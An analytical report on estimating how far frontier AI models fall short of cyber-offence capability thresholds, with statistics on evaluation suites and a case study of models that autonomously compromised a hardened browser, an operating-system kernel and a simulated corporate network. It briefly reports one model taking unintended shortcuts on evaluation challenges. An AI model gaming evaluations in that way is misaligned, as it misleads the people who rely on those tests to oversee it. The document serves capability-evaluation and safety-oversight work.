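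METR's software results suggest that the faster pace isn't limited to AISI's suite. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from those results, or 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. The Lyptus study of hacking tasks found a doubling time of about six months, which would make the example margin a year.

Epoch AI measures progress in months without using human completion times. Its cyber index is built mostly from tests of exploit development and is a modified version of its general index of AI capability. Epoch AI adjusts for the ceilings on some of these tests, and reports that assuming any ceiling of 50% or more for ExploitGym gives similar results.

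A model's lead over the trend, in months, is its distance above the trend line divided by the line's monthly slope. If the index normally rises by 2 points a month and a model is 14 points above the line, it is 7 months ahead. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

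These distances are measured from a trend, not from a threshold. Turning them into margins would require deciding where on the index a threshold lies, which Epoch AI doesn't attempt. The margins would also depend on the mix of tests in the index. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from large gains on four sets of tests, and a threshold for finding unknown flaws might require different tests.

The index shows how far one release can depart from the trend. Suppose a developer calculated a margin of 9.4 months for its current model, and its next model was 7 months ahead of the trend. That would leave only 2.4 months to cover the normal gap between releases. If the jump were 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, it would exceed the margin by itself.

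### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A developer that expects such jumps can set an alert threshold. This threshold is deliberately low, unlike OpenAI's indicative thresholds, to leave a buffer for what might happen before the next test.

In February 2025, Google described an alert threshold as a specific cutoff on a set of "early warning evaluations", which flags that a model may reach a critical capability level before the company runs the evaluations again. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets alert thresholds also draw on expert assessments and other information, so an alert need not correspond to a score.

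Google DeepMind relies mainly on the 12 Hard challenges in its set of 50 for evidence about its critical level for cyber. The table gives results from the 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues and from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), with Wilson intervals added.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | 95% interval | Verdict on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1 of 12 | 1% to 35% | Alert threshold not yet reached |
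| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | 25% to 75% | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 65% to 99% | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |

Another version of the paper's results has Gemini 2.0 Flash solving none of the 12.

The jump from 6 to 11 is only moderately strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is more capable than the older models. If it solved everything they did, the two results differ on five challenges, and if the models were equally able, all five would go to the same model about 6% of the time. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro had taken an unintended shortcut on two of the 11. Its experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and kept them in the count as a precaution.

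Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and ran between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge. A challenge with a 1% chance of success per attempt would count as solved about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 Hard challenges, which was enough to show that it had passed the alert threshold but not how far it remained below the critical level. Google DeepMind had expected this limitation and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google described the result as preliminary and said it confirmed that the model was still below the critical level.

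"Confirmed" is a little strong. Solving none of the 13 challenges is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true solve rate of up to a fifth, and Google didn't say how many solves would have changed the verdict. Epoch AI identifies the new set as CyScenarioBench, on which GPT-5.5 averaged 26% five months later.

ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party page that quotes Google's document, gives the same verdict for the next model, which passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, and its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses that model against the critical cyber level, with separate sections on elicitation and outside testing. Later that month, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced an even stronger model and advertised its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. The verdicts on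 Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro are a poor guide to how close either Gemini 4 model is to the critical level.

The verdicts for three generations of models, from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1, are worded the same, so a reader can't tell from them whether the margin shrank slightly or almost disappeared.

Under Google's April framework, when a model triggers an alert, the company assesses how near the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response. If it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This makes sense because an alert that every new model sets off stops being informative. But a developer that moves the threshold after each alert has no warning system, so it ought to have evidence from a harder test before moving it. Google DeepMind at least had such a test for Gemini 3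 Pro, and it kept its cyber safeguards in place.

### A rule for saying "below"

A developer can make its verdicts depend less on judgement by calling a model below a capability threshold only if the upper end of the model's interval is below the alert threshold. Otherwise, the developer says it can't rule out that the model has reached the capability threshold, or looks for better evidence.

To see how often this rule would go wrong, suppose the alert threshold is a true success rate of 50% on a pool of hard tasks, and a model gets one scored result on each of 12. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 53% if the model solves three tasks and 45% if it solves two, so the rule places the model below the threshold only if it solves two or fewer. The last column shows a cruder rule, which places the model below the threshold if it solves fewer than half the tasks.

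| Model's true success rate | Called below, interval rule | Called below, raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 39% | 95% |
| 40% | 8% | 67% |
| 50% (at the alert threshold) | 2% | 39% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 16% |

Comparing raw scores clears a model that is exactly at the alert threshold almost 40% of the time, while the interval rule does so only 2% of the time. However, the interval rule usually fails to clear models that should be cleared, including 61% of those with a true rate of 25%.

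Adding tasks reduces the second kind of error without increasing the first. On a suite of 40 tasks, the rule clears a model that solves 13 or fewer. A model with a true solve rate of 25% is then cleared about 90% of the time, while a model at the alert threshold is still cleared only 2% of the time.

A suite of 12 tasks is too small for a low alert threshold. Even if a model solves none of them, its interval extends to 24%, so if the threshold were 20%, no result would let a developer call the model below it. This is worth working out before running the test, because a developer who discovers it afterwards will be tempted to choose a narrower interval.

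The rule protects only against chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, but weak agent software lowers it to 25% during the test. The table's second row then applies, and the rule clears the model 39% of the time instead of 2%. An evaluator who suspects this kind of error has to raise the upper end of the interval by as much as better elicitation might plausibly add to the score.

### How large the buffer should be

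If an alert threshold has to give warning before the next test, its distance from the capability threshold depends on how long that will be and how fast models improve. With the capability threshold at 40 hours and six months between tests, the alert threshold should be at

40 / 2^(6/D)

hours, where D is the doubling time in months. With D at 8 it is 24 hours, and with D at 4.7 it is 16.5.

A model with a horizon of 10 hours, and an interval from 5 to 20 hours, passes the interval rule under the slower trend and fails it under the faster one, even though the model and the capability threshold are the same. Google's framework addresses this case by letting the company run its evaluations more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate.

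These figures also treat the 40-hour threshold as exact. If the threshold might really be 20 hours, a cautious developer using the faster trend would set the alert at about 8 hours, and the 10-hour model would already be past it.

Google also applies a "safety margin" when deciding whether a model has reached a critical level. The term refers to an allowance for uncertainty, including the limits of Google's threat modelling and tests, not to the model's distance from the threshold. If, after making this allowance, Google can't rule out that a model has reached the level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards.

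The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the term in the same sense. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Cyber offence is one of the risks it covers.

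The code requires a safety margin appropriate to the risk but doesn't set its size. The margin must allow for three sources of uncertainty: models may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may be wrong, and safeguards may fail. The assessment could be wrong because, for instance, the evaluators drew out too little of the model's ability, and past errors in similar assessments are another reason to doubt it. A margin calculated only from the standard error of a test score would therefore leave out most of what the code requires.

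The reference to past accuracy is the most practical part. A developer that has made a dozen predictions about its next model's scores can use the size of its past errors as a minimum for the safety margin. Prediction errors are often larger than statistical ones, as AISI's experience with its two trends suggests.

The code also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. This estimate is close to a margin in months with an interval.

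### Getting from scores to harm through expert judgement

In practice, the weakest part of this calculation is the position of the capability threshold, which has so far been taken as given, with some error around it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, acknowledges that setting cyber thresholds and judging models against them can be hard.

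Google's method starts from the costs of real attacks. Its researchers divided more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms, into seven phases each, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The test challenges cover skills used in these phases, so the results are meant to indicate how much cheaper a model would make an attack.

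Suppose an attack costs $1 million, with $100,000 spent on reconnaissance, $500,000 on developing tools and $400,000 on everything else. If a model could automate 80% of the reconnaissance, 50% of the tool development and 10% of the rest, it would save $370,000, or 37%. Another expert might think the model could automate only 20% of the tool development, which would reduce the saving to 22%.

One or two experts per attack can reveal little about how much experts in general would disagree. Surveying more would help, although experts who have read the same reports may make the same mistakes.

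To convert a cost reduction into an amount of harm, someone has to estimate how many more attacks would happen at the lower price, how many would succeed, and how much damage each would do. Suppose each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, which is optimistic for a kind of attack that has never happened. If the errors are independent, the product of the three estimates is uncertain by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. A central estimate of $30 billion in added damage would then have a range of roughly $9 billion to $100 billion.

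Malcolm Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried a more direct link in a 2025 pilot study. They asked experts to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario using information from Cybench. The researchers considered the method promising but in need of improvement. But Cybench has since saturated, and any mapping of this kind has to move to a harder test every year or so, with new estimates from the experts each time.

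The links experts draw between scores and harm are also hard to check. In biology, Google considered early results from a randomised trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. A cyber equivalent would give groups of people different models and compare what they could do to realistic, defended systems. Such trials could test whether a certain score goes with a certain improvement in an attacker's results, which would leave less to judgement. They couldn't show how many people would choose to attack.

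A threshold can also move because the developer changes its method. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm. Google considered the new version better calibrated, and it may be, but a plot of the margin over time would show an increase between the two models mainly because the threshold had moved. Cyber thresholds could also move for reasons outside the developer's method. A system that counts as hardened today may become an easy target once attackers have better tools, and defenders can use the same models to fix flaws in their systems.

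### Whether to publish a number

The strongest objection to numerical margins is that nobody has shown that any score corresponds to a capability threshold. The 40 hours in the example are invented, and a developer would have to infer a real figure from words such as "many" and "hardened". An interval of 3 to 16 months then looks like a measurement, even though it depends partly on how someone interpreted the threshold's wording. Readers may also remember the estimate of 9.4 months and forget the uncertainty around it.

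A company that is free to set the threshold can also misuse that freedom by choosing one that gives its new model a comfortable margin.

Verdicts in words have these problems too. A developer who calls a model "below" the threshold has also decided what the threshold means and how much error to allow for, but hasn't written those decisions down. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, and a few weeks later it couldn't rule out Critical for its next model. Outsiders couldn't tell from the first verdict whether such a change would be surprising.

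Publishing a margin with an interval also lets readers check the developer's confidence against what happens, which they can't do with a bare "not reached". If a developer publishes a margin of 9 months with a 90% interval of 3 to 16, and a model reaches the threshold after 2 months, readers can see that the estimate was too confident. After several releases, they can check whether about 90% of the developer's intervals contained the outcome.

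Some decisions require at least a rough estimate of how far a model is below the threshold. The interval between tests, the size of a safety buffer and the deadline for new safeguards all depend on how soon a model might reach the threshold. A developer who refuses to estimate the margin still has to set these, and will rely on an unstated estimate.

Numbers are easiest to justify for changes in a model's position, because two models tested on the same unsaturated suite with the same budget can be compared with a proper interval, however the threshold is defined. The case for them is weakest for the absolute distance to a threshold like Critical. For that distance, a developer could report the model's position with its interval, then list the margins for several defensible threshold positions. If the model is at 10 hours and its position doubles every 4.7 months, thresholds of 20, 40 and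 80 hours give central margins of 4.7, 9.4 and 14.1 months. Readers who think hardened targets take an expert 20 hours can then use the first figure, and if the developer disagrees, they can debate the number of hours rather than the meaning of "below".

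## What happened to the margin between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published no such list for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated the model High and below Critical in June 2026, then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical less than ten weeks later. Evaluators ran several of the same tests on both models, so we can check whether Sol's results gave any sign of how close it was to the Critical threshold.

### From High to Critical in seven months

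| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| February | Deploys the first model it treats as High |
| 26 June | Rates GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna High, and none of them Critical |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Places Astra at Critical |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

According to *GPT-5.6 Security* (Pignati, 2026), the June date is the date of the first GPT-5.6 system card. The 9 July version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives the same verdict and lists three earlier models that OpenAI had treated as High, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex.

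After a few days of internal test results, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it announced this the next day. Confirming the verdict took another 25 days.

The margin lasted 67 days, or 2.2 months, from Sol's first card to the verdict on Astra. AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, 67 days is about half a doubling, which would put the threshold at tasks only 1.4 times as long as those Sol could do. It seems more likely that Astra was well ahead of the trend. The 67 days may also overstate how long the margin lasted, because Astra was almost certainly in training before Sol's card came out and could have passed the threshold some time before anyone tested it.

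### Why OpenAI placed Sol below Critical

OpenAI tied only one of its own tests of Sol, VulnLMP, to the Critical threshold. It ran three other exploit and bug-finding suites for information only. In VulnLMP, a model looks for flaws in real, widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and tries to turn the flaws into exploits. The model gets the source code and can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. A crash counts only as a lead, and to earn more credit the model needs evidence from a checking system it doesn't control.

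OpenAI reports that Sol found promising memory flaws and gained partial control over some of them, including one that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit. As with GPT-5.5, the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work and how to develop them. OpenAI extended the verdict to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on other tests.

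OpenAI didn't state a margin, and it published too little about VulnLMP to calculate one. The card omits the number of programs, the number of attempts and the computing budget. If Sol tried five programs and failed on all of them, its true success rate on such programs could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI qualified this verdict in its release post. It said that Sol had failed to build a full exploit for Chromium or Firefox "under the conditions tested", and acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing Sol in phases.

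Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how much better Sol was than GPT-5.5. Irregular found it equal or slightly stronger. AISI found a larger improvement, with Sol completing The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Two equally able models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. AISI judged that Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them. That is well short of attacking the hardened targets in the Critical threshold.

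### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, but others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration, so a solved challenge doesn't always mean the model found a zero-day.

Irregular ran the suite on Sol twice, first for Sol's release and again alongside Astra. The table combines the counts in the GPT-5.6 system card with those Irregular published for Astra.

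| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.5, first run | Sol, first run | Sol, second run | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 (7%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 5 of 80 (6%) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 3 of 69 (4%) | 4 of 67 (6%) | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 11 of 205 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra's lead over Sol is much too large to be luck. The 95% Wilson intervals are 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol.

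Sol's score rose from 10% to 15% between the two runs. Irregular had changed the set of challenges, and device shortages had altered the counts in the first run. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's original one would suggest that Astra solved four times as large a share, but on the same challenges it solved 2.5 times as many. Even with a suite of about 200 tasks, a developer therefore has to rerun the old model to measure progress properly.

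The difficulty labels are also unreliable. Irregular assigns them by predicting how hard each challenge will be, and in the second run both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The zeros on Elite challenges are weak evidence on their own, and results from the lower tiers therefore do little to help interpret them.

Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had placed Sol below Critical because of a very similar finding. A developer with only Irregular's report could have written almost the same verdict for Astra.

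### OpenAI's tests on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI got a different result when its own experts had Astra work on hardened software, including a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, web access, and ordinary research tools such as debuggers. It could split the work among up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model.

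The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. In most vulnerability research with AI, by contrast, a person points the model at a promising part of the program and stops it from pursuing dead ends.

| Target | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, first build | 29 hours | Full compromise, but the build lacked some of the normal protections |
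| Browser, official stable release | 12 more hours | Full compromise |
| Operating system, hardened configuration | Under 12 hours | Full control from an ordinary user's account |

The experts found the problem with the first browser build only after Astra had succeeded. If they had missed it, OpenAI would have counted an attack on weakened software as one on a hardened target. The experts asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it did.

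That request was technically a human intervention, and the threshold requires a model to work without any. But it contained no expert advice on attacking the browser. An unskilled attacker could have done much the same by trying the exploit on an ordinary copy of the browser and telling the model that the exploit had failed.

OpenAI's accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws to take control. According to the system card published two days later, Astra found several flaws but needed only one for the finished exploit.

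OpenAI doesn't say how many targets Astra attacked or how many attempts it made at each. The number of attempts matters less here than it did for Sol, because a success shows that a model can do the task however many attempts it took, while a failure may only mean that the model had too few. The number of targets still matters for the word "many" in the threshold, because two successes out of two would be stronger evidence than two out of ten.

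### Why the two sets of results differ

The results are compatible because Irregular and OpenAI tested different targets in different ways. The browser tests are the clearest example. In Irregular's tests, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the content sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, switched off. Irregular notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would also need a way out of that sandbox, which Astra found in OpenAI's test.

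OpenAI also probably put far more effort into each target than Irregular did. Astra used up to 64 subagents for 41 hours on the browser, which is at most about 2,600 subagent-hours. Giving each of Irregular's 226 challenges the same amount of time would have taken almost 600,000 subagent-hours. Irregular's environments also had no public internet access, while Astra could use the web in OpenAI's tests. Some of Irregular's targets were phones and other products that the model had to reverse-engineer.

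Budget is probably a large part of the explanation, given how much scores on long hacking tasks rise with it. But OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither has published results for the same target under both set-ups, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

OpenAI's tests are the more relevant evidence for the threshold's first condition, which covers building zero-day exploits. That condition is about what a model can do, so a success with a large budget counts even if the model fails with a small one. OpenAI also used real, hardened targets, as the condition requires.

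Irregular's results better show how widely the ability applies, because a browser and an operating system are only two systems, though very widely used. On FrontierCyber, Astra also found zero-days in phones and databases, including one that let an attacker run commands on servers with the latest release of a widely used database system. Astra's results on Sandbox Bench also suggest a broad ability. Together these results are reasonable evidence that the ability covers "many" systems, although some of the targets were less protected than the condition seems to require.

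Outsiders can't check the decisive tests, because OpenAI ran them itself and is withholding the names of the products while their makers fix the flaws. But it would have been odd for OpenAI to claim Critical falsely, since the verdict delayed its own release and obliged it to add costly safeguards. The makers of the browser and the operating system have also received the vulnerability reports and can tell whether the flaws are real.

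### The network that AISI expected to last

Independent evidence about the second condition, which concerns whole attacks on hardened targets, came three months later, on 1 December. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a paper on Zero Energy, its simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

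| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is fair if the model's actions had nothing to do with the problem. Counting it as a failure would reduce the 95% lower bound on the model's success rate from 76% to 66%, which is still far from Sol's result.

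AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

Three features of the test limit what it shows about real attacks. The first is a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra an unintended foothold inside the network, so it didn't have to gain all of its access by itself. This may have made the range easier than its designers intended, but it can't explain the difference between Astra and Sol if Sol had the same foothold.

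No security team was watching either. This is a serious omission because evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's shorter challenges. A typical success took the model almost two days, which would give defenders a long time to notice it.

The third is that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for measuring capability against a threshold, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results therefore don't show what someone could achieve with the public version.

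### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, so its chance of success under those conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The result is much weaker evidence of how it would do against any other network.

The 12 runs were all attempts at the same task, with the same machines, the same defences and the same mistake in the set-up. If the model can either always or never break into a given network, the runs count as one observation, and one success in one attempt is consistent with the model being able to break into as few as 5% of similar networks. One run on each of 12 different networks would improve the estimate far more than another hundred runs on Zero Energy.

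The network's design also gives reason to believe that the result applies elsewhere. AISI built Zero Energy to follow many recommended defensive practices and to be harder than its earlier ranges, so a model that beats it every time should also beat plenty of networks with weaker protection. This argument depends on how closely Zero Energy resembles real networks, which experts can judge better than anyone can calculate. The NCSC evidently thought the resemblance close enough to act on. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, says that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculus for all organisations.

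The range no longer separates the strongest models by score. Both Astra models solved every completed run, but the newer one took about a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

### Whether Sol's scores could have given warning

The verdict on Sol itself has held up. Sol solved one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench and never got through Zero Energy. The one gap in the evidence is that OpenAI hasn't reported giving Sol the set-up in which Astra broke the browser and the operating system. OpenAI says Sol's VulnLMP campaigns were supervised and redirected along the way, so Sol may have had more guidance than Astra did, but a direct comparison would be better.

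A careful reader in July could have concluded that the next model might well be Critical. The best evidence for this is the description of Sol's failures on VulnLMP. Sol was already doing most of the work of a vulnerability researcher on hardened programs, and it had got further than GPT-5.5 with the same flaw. OpenAI had identified one main obstacle, judgement in developing exploits, and an improvement there could raise the success rate sharply within a single release. OpenAI also said that defenders had an advantage because Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but warned that this advantage might narrow.

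The scores gave much less reason to expect it. Sol had done little better than GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench or on Irregular's shorter challenges. FrontierCyber was the best basis for a forecast because it showed some progress and had the most tasks. Sol's odds of solving a challenge there were 1.9 times GPT-5.5's. If the odds had risen by the same factor again, Astra would have solved about 57 of the 226 challenges in the second run, but it solved 86.

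But that forecast was so imprecise that Astra's result could hardly have contradicted it. If we treat the first runs of GPT-5.5 and Sol as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the improvement is a factor of 0.9 to 4.1. The next model could then have solved as few as 30 challenges, fewer than Sol did, or as many as 95, more than Astra did.

Even a perfect forecast of 86 would not have revealed the crossing, because nobody had decided which FrontierCyber score corresponds to Critical. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra all scored zero on the Elite tier, which contains the hardest targets, so a developer waiting for the first Elite success would have missed the change. VulnLMP, as OpenAI reported it, could not have measured the approach either, because OpenAI reported the same verdict for GPT-5.5 and Sol and retired the test before Astra's card.

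Judging by the numbers alone, the stronger argument is therefore that the scores gave no usable warning. The written findings justified treating the margin as possibly very short, which is a weaker claim than predicting a crossing within ten weeks. Epoch AI's estimate that one model, Mythos Preview, was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend supported the same caution. OpenAI would have needed evidence that Sol was more than a year short of Critical to be confident that its next model would stay below that threshold, and it had no such evidence.

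OpenAI found that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold by testing Astra itself during development. The internal work it paused in August had lacked some of the protections that the framework requires while a Critical model is in development. An earlier warning would have let OpenAI put them in place first.
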